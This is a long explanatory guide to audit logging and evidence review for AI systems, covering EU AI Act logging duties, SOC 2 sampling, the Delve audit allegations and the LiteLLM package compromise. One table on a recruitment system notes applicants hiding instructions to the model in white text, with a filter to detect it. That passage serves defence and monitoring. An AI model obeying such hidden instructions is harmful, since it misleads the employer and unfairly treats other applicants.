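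Write-once storage protects better against insiders than a separate account does, because it doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. Some products have a weaker mode that lets selected administrators override the lock, so the reviewer should check the mode and ask one of those administrators to try deleting a test record. A separate account makes mistakes easier to correct, but it moves the trust to another group of people at the same company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

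The two work best together, with write-once storage inside the separate account. The mistaken password is then harder to deal with. *aiAuthZ* solves this by encrypting the sensitive text and calculating the chain from hashes of it. The company can erase the text after the retention period, and the chain still passes the check. This works less well for short, predictable items. Anyone with the hash of a four-digit code can try all 10,000 possibilities, so such items shouldn't be hashed on their own.

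### Recording everything or recording selectively

Suppose an assistant makes one million model calls a day. Each call generates 1 KB of metadata, which includes every field in the event table but no conversation text. The conversation and retrieved passages average 8 KB, and the system prompt takes 12 KB.

| What the company keeps | Per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 1 KB | 1 GB | 365 GB |
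| Metadata and conversation | 9 KB | 9 GB | 3.3 TB |
| All of it, with the system prompt every time | 21 KB | 21 GB | 7.7 TB |

Copies of the same system prompt make up more than half of the last row, and a fingerprint can replace them. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a full year of the largest log would cost about $153 a month to store. Making logs searchable usually costs more. At an assumed 50 cents for each gigabyte added, the largest log would cost about $3,800 a year and the smallest about $180. A second copy would roughly double the storage bill. These are small sums for a company with a million calls a day, so cost is a weak argument against keeping metadata for every call. The argument is stronger for images, audio or agents that make hundreds of calls per task.

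False alarms are a bigger problem than storage. At a million calls a day, an alert that is wrong once in 10,000 calls would go off falsely 100 times a day, and the security team would soon ignore it. This is a reason to choose alerts carefully, but a company can still keep records that trigger no alert and search them only after an incident.

Selective recording has the opposite weakness, because someone has to guess in advance what an investigator will need, and developers may guess differently from auditors. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects that showed some concern for matters such as privacy and fairness. Even in these projects, developers commonly logged how well a model performed but not measures of whether it treated groups equally. The study was about fairness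 rather than security, but developers can easily leave out refused calls and permission changes too, since these records don't help them fix bugs.

The best argument for recording less is that the log itself is dangerous. A complete set of conversations puts customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes passwords in one searchable place, so an intruder might prefer it to the model. OpenTelemetry recommends that software not record instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For busy production systems or sensitive text, it suggests storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the main record. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest hashes and redacted summaries that point to a more closely guarded log.

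The retailer should keep the metadata of every call, and every access and configuration event, for at least a year. Configuration events are so few that leaving any out saves almost nothing. It should also record the conversation text, because the complaint about a late parcel would have been hard to investigate without it, but it can delete most of the text sooner because most complaints arrive within weeks. If it keeps all the text for 60 days, and longer only for disputed conversations, it holds about 480 GB at a time instead of 2.9 TB. Any legal minimum takes priority over these periods.

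The choice of events needs checking after each incident, as part of the review AU-2 requires. The reviewer can list the questions investigators asked and mark those they couldn't answer from the trail. If investigators twice had to guess which help article the assistant had read, the retailer should start recording the article's version.

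## What European law requires AI systems to log

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, makes logging compulsory for some of them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU will have less freedom than the retailer, which can largely decide for itself what to log and how long to keep it. Article 12 contains the main logging duty, and Articles 19 and 26 set the retention periods, but none of the three applies yet.

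### Which systems the law covers

Article 12 covers only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example. The retailer's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk on either ground.

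*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a system in a field covered by Annex III isn't always high-risk. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. A tool that converts CVs into a single file format might therefore be exempt, but one that scores applicants won't be.

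### What Article 12 requires

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody substantially modifies it
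- helping the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it after the sale
- helping the deployer, the organization that uses it, to monitor it in operation

Article 12 does not specify any events that a recruitment system must record. It requires only that the system be able to record events, so a provider might argue that recording can be available but switched off, like invocation logging on Bedrock. That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor the system, but a reviewer should still check that recording is both available and switched on.

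The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. These systems must be able to record at least four things:

| Minimum content | Example |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | The cameras ran from 08:00 to 11:30 on June 3 |
| Reference database | Watchlist, version 12 |
| Input that led to a match | The image of the matching face |
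| People who verified the result | Officers 204 and 317 |

The last item exists because two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

This list would need changes to suit a recruitment system. In face recognition, the person matched is most at risk, so it makes sense to keep the matching image. Errors in recruitment are most likely to harm applicants the system doesn't select, and a log of only successful applicants would leave them out.

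Some compliance tools supply their own lists of required fields. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI system that looks for shortcomings under the Act, treats a system ID, time, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 doesn't list them for recruitment. If one is missing, the reviewer should ask why, not assume that the company has broken the law.

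### Provider and deployer

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The company that sells the ranking software | The employer that uses it |
| Main duty | Build in automatic recording | Monitor the system, following the provider's instructions |
| Retention | At least six months, for logs under its control (Article 19) | At least six months, for logs under its control (Article 26) |

If the software runs on the provider's servers, the provider usually holds the full log and the employer has only what it has downloaded. The employer should make sure its contract gives it access to the rest, because it may have to answer a rejected applicant's complaint after the provider has deleted its copy.

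Six months is the minimum retention period for a high-risk system's logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different one. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The default retention period for Copilot's audit records is 180 days, which is one to four days shorter than six months, depending on the starting date. A high-risk system with that setting would therefore delete its records too early.

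Many providers of recruitment software rent a general-purpose model from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider remains responsible for the recruitment system's compliance, though it may struggle to get the necessary information from the model's developer. For its logs, the provider needs at least the exact version of the model that answered each request.

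### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

A system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Software that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 12 until its first major redesign. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its provider and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design hasn't changed.

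Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only such standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 covered quality management.

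### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging AI systems in general, and the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it to meet Article 12. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. In Europe, prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on May 30, 2027 and ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14, 2027, which would leave companies about six months to adapt. Given the earlier delays, waiting for the final texts is risky for companies.

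The draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing events and sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended field, or drift, meaning a gradual change in the model's performance.
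- **Human oversight:** interventions by the people who supervise the system.

The technical documentation has to justify the choice of events to log and explain what happens when the log runs out of memory. A reviewer could test this by filling a small log store and checking whether the system stops, raises an alert or silently overwrites old records. According to the draft, developers can't fully know which events are important until the system is running, so they will have to revise their first list.

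CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. If a monthly check for bias fails to run in June, the log should record that. The draft also explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without version numbers is unlikely to meet that definition.

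### From risks to events in a recruitment system

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to how a provider can turn the open wording of Article 12 into a list of events to log. The guide isn't binding, and it predates the Omnibus. The provider starts with the measures it has adopted against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It decides whether each measure needs a record as evidence and documents the decision. It then does the same for its monitoring after sale and for human oversight. Each record needs a purpose, a scope, a list of fields and somebody responsible for it. The provider repeats the exercise when the system's circumstances change.

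One of AESIA's examples is a system that evaluates employees for promotion, which is close to recruitment. Its suggested records include who took each action, the candidates' profiles and scores, the final decisions with reasons, and alerts about patterns such as frequent promotion of one gender. The example gives the aim of preventing discrimination and a list of fields, but it doesn't show which measure needs which field.

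A hypothetical system that ranks job applicants for a hotel chain illustrates how the method might work. Punzi and colleagues divide such systems into five stages: the software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides.

| Risk | Measure | Event to record | ISO/IEC trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
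| The software misreads an unusual CV layout | A recruiter checks any CV in which it found no work history | CV flagged; recruiter's correction | Operation |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in white text | A filter looks for invisible text | Text found; filter version; action taken | Automated monitoring |
| The ranking disadvantages older applicants | Monthly comparison of shortlisting rates by age group | Rates; model version; alert, or failure to run | Automated monitoring |
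| A new model version changes the rankings | The provider ranks 200 test CVs again before release | Old and new versions; test result; approver | Automated monitoring |
| Recruiters accept the ranking without looking | They must open a CV before rejecting it | CV opened; decision; reason for departing from the ranking | Human oversight |

The stages matter because a final score doesn't show where an error began. For example, an applicant with 12 years of experience may get a low score because the software ignored the second column of the CV. If the log refers to the extracted information as well as the score, the reviewer can see that the scoring worked correctly on bad data.

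The log must include rejected applicants so that shortlisting rates can be compared by age. Suppose 600 people apply for a job, and the system shortlists 36 of the 450 who are under 50 (8%) but only four of the 150 who are 50 or older (under 3%). A log of only the 40 shortlisted applicants would lack the totals needed to calculate these rates. The difference doesn't prove discrimination, but the provider should investigate it.

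Checking for bias may require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to process this information for this purpose, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The hotel chain should therefore keep the information separate from the ordinary log, where only the result of the comparison needs to be recorded.

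A reviewer needs the wider event table based on the Brown design as well as this list, because Article 12 doesn't expressly mention failed sign-ins, new keys or changed permissions.

### Whether the log shows human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many failures of this oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the person and the system, when somebody was supposed to check the output, how misunderstandings were corrected, and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline chatbot's wrong advice, but does not test whether such records improve oversight.

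The hotel chain's recruiter confirms the rejection of 560 applicants in 14 minutes, an average of 1.5 seconds each. An ordinary log has 560 valid entries, each with an applicant, a score and her approval. A reviewer can see from the timestamps that she worked too fast, but if she had spread the same clicks over two days, the timestamps would look normal. The log would also need to record which CVs she opened. If she opened only nine, most of the rejections had no real human check.

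It is less certain whether Article 12 requires such records. The paper calls ordinary logs insufficient for compliance, but Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify human verifiers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers left the matter open elsewhere. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more convincing. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but relies mainly on Article 14 because such a log may still not show that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. CEN's committee has separated them too, and Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists human oversight as a separate part of the standard, still under development.

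The best argument against recording more is that it would put employees under surveillance. A log of every CV a recruiter opens also shows how fast she works, and her manager may use it to set targets. The log can also be misleading, because a recruiter who knows about it can open each CV and leave it on the screen while doing something else. Companies that sell software to other businesses may not know who the individual users are. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identify the customer organization but not the person overseeing the AI. Identifying that person would mean changing its sign-in and logging systems, and might conflict with data protection.

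Cost is a weaker objection here. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds expense and can slow a system down, but two or three extra entries per applicant take up very little space. Changing software that has no individual accounts would cost more.

The hotel chain can get most of the benefit with limited records. It should log that a recruiter opened a CV, what she decided and why she departed from the ranking, but not her keystrokes or screen. A code can replace her name, with the key held by someone outside her department. Managers would see totals for each vacancy, and an investigator could identify the recruiter after a complaint. In a small office, colleagues may guess whose code it is, so the company also needs a rule against using the log to assess performance.

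### Retention and privacy

Keeping logs longer helps people who complain late. CEN's draft says that if harm is irreversible, the provider should keep the log until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not suspect discrimination for months. Six months of logs would be ample under German equal treatment law, which generally gives applicants two months to demand compensation, but far too short under the French labor code, which allows five years for a discrimination claim.

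The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The CVs a hiring system processes contain addresses, career gaps and sometimes health problems. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to whatever they contain, so it is easiest to protect applicants before their data is logged.

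The hotel chain could keep the CVs in its applicant database and put only an ID, a hash and the score in the log. If it deletes a CV after the hiring decision, the log will still show which file the system read, but nobody will be able to repeat the ranking. The chain should therefore keep the CV for as long as it expects complaints, and the much less sensitive log for longer. An applicant who asks the chain to erase everything after two months can probably get the CV deleted if nobody needs it, but not the log entries, because the GDPR exempts data that a company is legally required to keep.

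If the log contains text, the access matrix should have a separate column for it, because an engineer investigating slow responses needs times and error codes but not the text of cover letters. AESIA recommends recording who opened the records, with what level of permission, from where and when. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, says outsiders should get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

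Redaction, the removal of identifying details, protects less than it seems to. Software can reliably find an email address, but it may miss that "head chef at the island's only hotel" identifies one person. Redaction can also remove evidence. If an applicant complains that the system marks down foreign names, investigators can't check the complaint using a log without names. One solution is to redact the copy most staff use and keep the original for a shorter period, accessible only to those who investigate complaints.

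### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and the Times argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

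OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said it stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, although OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose agreements with OpenAI barred it from storing their calls.

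The parties then argued about a sample of conversations. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. In the autumn OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details. She decided that removing those details and applying confidentiality rules to the lawyers would protect users enough, and Judge Stein agreed in January 2026.

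The publishers had a reasonable case for seeing more than the matches, because conversations that don't reproduce their articles may also help a court decide whether OpenAI's use was fair. But users had no part in the negotiations, and people often tell a chatbot things that identify them even if they don't give their name. Customers with a no-storage agreement had the strongest protection, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to hand over.

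European companies face a similar conflict. AESIA's guide says they can't destroy records involved in legal proceedings until they have authorization, so the hotel chain needs a way to suspend deletion for one vacancy or applicant without keeping the whole log indefinitely. A reviewer can test this with two dummy records due to expire the next day. The reviewer asks the company to preserve one, checks two days later that only the other has been deleted, then lifts the hold and checks that the preserved record is deleted too.

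## Sampling the evidence: SOC 2 audits and the Delve allegations

A reviewer can use two dummy records to test whether a company's deletion rule works this week. To check whether somebody approved every prompt change last year, or whether every new access right had a reason, the reviewer needs that year's real records. There are usually too many to read, so the reviewer checks a sample. Customers of an AI company mostly see the results of such sampling in a SOC 2 report.

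### SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2. The examination covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory. An independent licensed accountant carries out the examination, and the company gives the report to customers who want to know whether they can trust it with their data.

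A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Suppose a provider's policy requires a second person to approve every prompt change. For a Type I report, the auditor might confirm that the deployment pipeline was set to require an approval on June 30. For a Type II report, the auditor would also pick some changes made between January and June and look for each approval.

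| Part of the report | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Scope and overall opinion | Auditor |
| Management's assertion | A signed statement that the description is accurate | Company |
| System description | Services, infrastructure and security measures | Company |
| Controls, tests and results | Each control, how the auditor tested it, and the outcome | Company lists the controls, auditor writes the rest |
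| Other information | Optional explanations, for instance of a failed control | Company |

Because a provider lists its own controls, it can get a clean report that omits who can copy model weights or edit system prompts. The retailer with the customer-support assistant should search its provider's report for the components it depends on. It should also read the test results, because an auditor can find several deviations (sampled items where the control did not work as stated) and still give a favorable overall opinion.

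### Depth and coverage

NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A), the companion to its control catalogue, uses the same three methods as Ross and Pillitteri's guide: examine, interview and test. For each method, an assessor chooses the depth, which is how closely to look at something, and the coverage, which is how many things to look at.

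| Level | Depth of a test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The tester knows nothing about the internal workings | A representative sample |
| Focused | The tester knows something about them | A representative sample, plus items of particular importance |
| Comprehensive | The tester knows them in detail | A sufficiently large sample, plus items of particular importance |

For example, a reviewer might test whether administrators can delete log records. At basic depth, the reviewer signs in as an administrator and tries to delete one. At comprehensive depth, the reviewer studies the storage settings, encryption keys and expiry rules, then tries every route that might destroy a record. With 12 accounts, a sensible combination for a log store would be the comprehensive test in one account, for depth, and the basic test in all 12, for breadth.

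SP 800-53A doesn't give a number for "sufficiently large", so the reviewer has to work one out based on what the sample comes from.

### Five populations

A population is the complete set of items from which the reviewer draws a sample. The retailer has at least five of them, here with invented numbers:

| Population | One item | Size | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access grants | A right given to a person or program | 240 a year | Random sample, plus every grant involving keys or logs |
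| Access reviews | A scheduled review of everyone's rights | 4 a year | All |
| Log configurations | The log settings for one account and Region | 4 | All, with their history |
| Configuration changes | A change to the system prompt | 40 a year | All |
| API calls | A call to the model | 1 million a day | Search the whole log, then select by risk |

The populations need separate samples because they test different controls and differ so much in size. If the reviewer pooled all 284 grants, access reviews and prompt changes and drew 25 at random, the sample would contain about 21 grants, three or four prompt changes and probably no access reviews, so a clean result would be evidence mostly about grants.

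The auditor should sample from all the access reviews that policy requires, not just those the company completed. If the retailer skipped the July review, a list of completed reviews would include the other three but wouldn't show that one was missing. For each review, the auditor checks that the reviewers had a full list of access rights and that somebody then removed the rights they rejected. If the reviewers rejected 12 rights in October and the permission log shows only nine removals, the review failed, even if the form was signed.

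One wrong log setting affects every later event in that account, so the reviewer checks the setting in every account instead of sampling. If the company applies one shared template everywhere, the reviewer can check the template once, then confirm that every account uses it and that nobody can override it locally. In both cases the reviewer needs the change history for the whole period, because a setting that is on today could have been off for three and a half hours in March, as in the Bedrock example.

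### Proving that a population is complete

A sample can reveal faults only in items that are on the list it is drawn from. A list of prompt changes taken from the system that stores approvals is misleading because it omits unapproved changes, so every change sampled from it will have an approval. The list should come from the deployment pipeline, or better still from the running system, and the reviewer can then look for the approval for each change.

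The reviewer should run the export personally or watch someone run it, and note the search terms, the dates, the time zone and the number of records. A filter such as "status: closed" can remove exactly the items that matter. Then the reviewer compares the list with something that the same mistake would not affect:

- **Access grants.** On January 1 the retailer's settings contained 310 individual rights. The list has 240 grants and 215 removals during the year, so December 31 should show 310 + 240 − 215 = 335. The actual export shows 338, which means that at least three grants are missing from the list or that three removals never took effect. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the reviewer should also compare the two exports right by right.
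- **Prompt changes.** With one prompt at the start of the year and 40 changes, the retailer's request records should contain at most 41 different prompt fingerprints. (There may be fewer if a change restored an old prompt.) Any fingerprint that matches no listed version points to a missing change.
- **API calls.** The number of calls in the log should agree with the provider's usage figures. The reviewer also needs to test each route to the model and compare the log with a second source, because a route that nobody logs leaves no gap in the sequence of records.

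The reviewer then picks the sample using random numbers and records how they were generated so that someone else can repeat the selection. The company shouldn't choose the items, and it shouldn't learn which ones they are until it has handed over the complete list.

### How many items to check

The reviewer first chooses a tolerable deviation rate, p, which is the highest share of faulty items they could accept. They also choose b, the chance they will accept of finding no faults in the sample when the true rate is p.

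If a share p of a large population is faulty, one randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n items in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants this to be no more than b:

(1 − p)^n ≤ b

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(b). The logarithm of 1 − p is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sample is

n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

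With p = 5% and b = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the reviewer needs to check 59 items and find no exceptions.

| Tolerable deviation rate | Sample size if b = 10% | Sample size if b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

Auditors often check only 25 items for a control that operates many times a year. If all 25 are clean, the same equation gives a 95% upper bound on the deviation rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. If 11% of the items were faulty, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample. Finding no exceptions in 25 tests is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since in a population of 1,000 access grants it is compatible with over 100 bad ones.

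If the reviewer finds one deviation in a sample of 59, the upper bound rises from about 5% to about 8%. A reviewer who wants to allow for one deviation and keep the bound at 5% should plan for 93 items from the start. Testing 59 first, then another 34 if one is faulty, and accepting the control if those 34 are clean raises the risk of missing a 5% deviation rate from 5% to about 7.5%. The total is still 93 items, but the control can pass after either the first sample or the second.

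The cause of a deviation also matters. An approval entered a day late is a different problem from an administrator switching off the approval requirement, though each counts as one deviation.

### Small populations

The formula assumes a population so large that removing a few items barely alters the mix. For the retailer's 40 prompt changes, the reviewer has to count combinations instead. Suppose three of the 40 lacked approval, and the reviewer picks ten at random. The chance that all three are among the 30 the reviewer leaves out is

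(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) = 41%.

So a sample of a quarter of the population has a two-in-five chance of missing every unapproved change. To bring that chance below 5%, the reviewer would need to sample 25 of the 40, and by then it makes more sense to check all of them. The same applies to most of the important populations in an AI system, such as exports of model weights, uses of emergency access, and changes to log settings. Each rarely has more than a few dozen entries a year, and a single bad one can be serious.

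### Rare events among a million calls

The opposite problem arises with API calls. Suppose that ten of one day's million calls let a customer claim a refund on somebody else's order. A random sample of 25 calls has about a one in 4,000 chance (25 × 10 / 1,000,000) of including any of them. The reviewer would need to sample roughly 259,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the reviewer can state the fault as a rule, they can search every record instead of sampling. A search of all the day's records for refunds where the signed-in customer doesn't own the order will find all ten, as long as the records show both the signed-in customer and the order's owner. The reviewer can also search the whole log for calls with a revoked key, calls from an unknown network or records with no user. Before trusting a search that finds nothing, the reviewer should test it, for instance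 by creating a forbidden refund in a test account and checking that the search finds it.

A person has to read conversations to find some faults, such as bad advice to a customer about the returns policy, because no simple search can detect them. The reviewer can select conversations by risk, such as those in which a filter went off, those with the largest refunds, and those from the first hours after a prompt change. This finds more faults per hour of reading, but if six of 50 risky conversations are bad, it doesn't follow that 12% of all conversations are. To estimate that overall rate, the reviewer needs a separate random sample.

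These calculations also depend on the evidence for each item being real. In 2026, a public dispute began over whether hundreds of SOC 2 reports were based on real evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

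In December 2025, Delve's clients received an anonymous email with a link to a spreadsheet of other clients' audit reports. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later and told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who worked for one of the clients published an analysis of the leaked files after comparing notes with people at other clients.

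The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), 493 of the 494 contained the same oddly worded sentence about endpoint security, and all 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and results. In each Type II report, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test four controls because there had been no security incident, significant change of staff roles, cyber incident or departing customer to trigger them. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time. One of the four controls was having cyber insurance, which an auditor could have tested by asking for the policy document.

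| Allegation | Evidence offered | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delve generated the reports from one template | Nearly identical text for hundreds of companies | Companies use standard controls, so overlap is normal, and the templates come from auditors |
| The conclusions came before the evidence | Drafts with a final verdict but blanks for the company's description and signature | Customers edit a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report |
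| Delve supplied false evidence | Ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents | These are starting points, which customers must revise |
| The auditors merely signed | Final reports that differed from the drafts only in the signature | The auditors are established, independent firms, and customers can choose their own |

The answers come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. Kaushik's later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

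Delve's point about standard controls explains why the reports describe controls similarly, since two companies that both require security keys will say so in similar words, but it doesn't explain identical results. Suppose 98% of companies lose no customer in a three-month period, which is generous. The chance that 259 independent companies all lose none is 0.98^259, or about 0.5%, and that is for only one of the four controls. An innocent explanation would be that the text was a placeholder auditors were meant to replace, but deepdelver compared some published reports with their drafts and found the text unchanged.

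The leaked files are therefore strong evidence that somebody filled in test results from a template. They are weaker evidence about what the auditors did before signing, since an auditor could in principle have tested a control and left the standard wording in place. Whether an attacker stole the files has little bearing on this, since Delve has not shown that they are forgeries.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve, The Tech also reports, but an investor's decision doesn't establish fraud. More generally, the AICPA is asking its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' audits, to pay more attention to firms that produce many SOC 2 reports with outside platforms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. One concern is that these firms don't fit their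 tests to the client's risks. CertPro, a compliance company, says wider oversight of these peer reviewers is planned to start on June 1, 2026.

Customers can't wait for a ruling. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable themselves.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, which reportedly got its certifications with Delve's help, makes an AI gateway that gives developers access to more than 100 models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, four days after Delve's first reply to the allegations, somebody published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package. TechInformed reports that the code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machines it ran on and sent them to an outside address. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. A bug in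 the malicious code caused a crash that led to its discovery.

LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in its deployment pipeline. An attacker had taken over Trivy's releases days before. LiteLLM named three things that made the damage worse: different jobs shared one environment, that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version.

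None of these causes connects the attack to Delve, and a thorough SOC 2 audit might have missed them too. If LiteLLM's list of controls didn't mention keeping scanners away from release credentials, the auditor would have had no such control to test. An access matrix would have been more useful. If it had a row for the scanner and a column for the release keys, a reviewer would have found a filled cell that should have been empty. The attacker exploited much the same fault as the one in the retailer's pipeline, which could read every key.

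LiteLLM has since said it will seek new SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certifications, working with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and independent auditors. LiteLLM did not mention Delve in its announcement.

### Checks that expose prepared evidence

A customer who has only the report can still learn a lot from it. Real test results state how many items the auditor checked, which system they came from, and what went wrong. The customer can also ask for the same auditor's report on another supplier and compare the results word for word. A control that "could not be tested" is worth questioning, because the customer may know of an event that the auditor could have used to test it, such as the supplier changing its head of security in May.

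Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises companies to choose the auditor before the software platform, verify the auditor's independence, license and peer review status, and distrust promises of very fast results. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) tells readers to judge a report by its scope, the rigor of its tests and its findings. Both firms sell audits, so they benefit from recommending careful, expensive ones, but a customer can check an auditor's license for free.

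A reviewer with access to the company has stronger methods:

- Go back from the document to the system. If the minutes of an access review state that a manager examined 335 rights on October 3, the logs should show someone exporting that list on or before that day.
- Look at when the files were made. Four quarterly reviews that somebody created on the same afternoon are not quarterly reviews.
- Compute the fingerprint of every piece of evidence. Two employees shouldn't have submitted the same screenshot. (deepdelver alleges that Delve filled in identical evidence for staff who had done none of the tasks.)
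- Take a new screenshot or export of the setting and compare it with the one on file.
- Ask people who supposedly attended a meeting what they discussed.
- Use another department's records to test claims that nothing happened. The payroll system lists people who changed jobs, and the billing system lists customers who left.

The order in which the auditor worked is also evidence. The auditor should have written the plan before getting the results, and drawn the conclusion only after that. A reviewer can check this by asking for dated working papers, which an auditor who did the work will have.

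### Changes to the audit criteria

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed revising the criteria auditors use to judge a company's controls in a SOC 2 examination. Umesh reports that the draft combines overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. It also has new "points of focus" on AI, which are considerations to help companies and auditors, not a mandatory checklist. They cover AI governance, model monitoring, manipulation through prompts, poisoned data, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data management, and the risks of automated decisions.

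The public can comment until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most customers will therefore keep receiving reports under the old criteria well into 2028. Until then, it is up to them to ask whether a report covers prompts and models.

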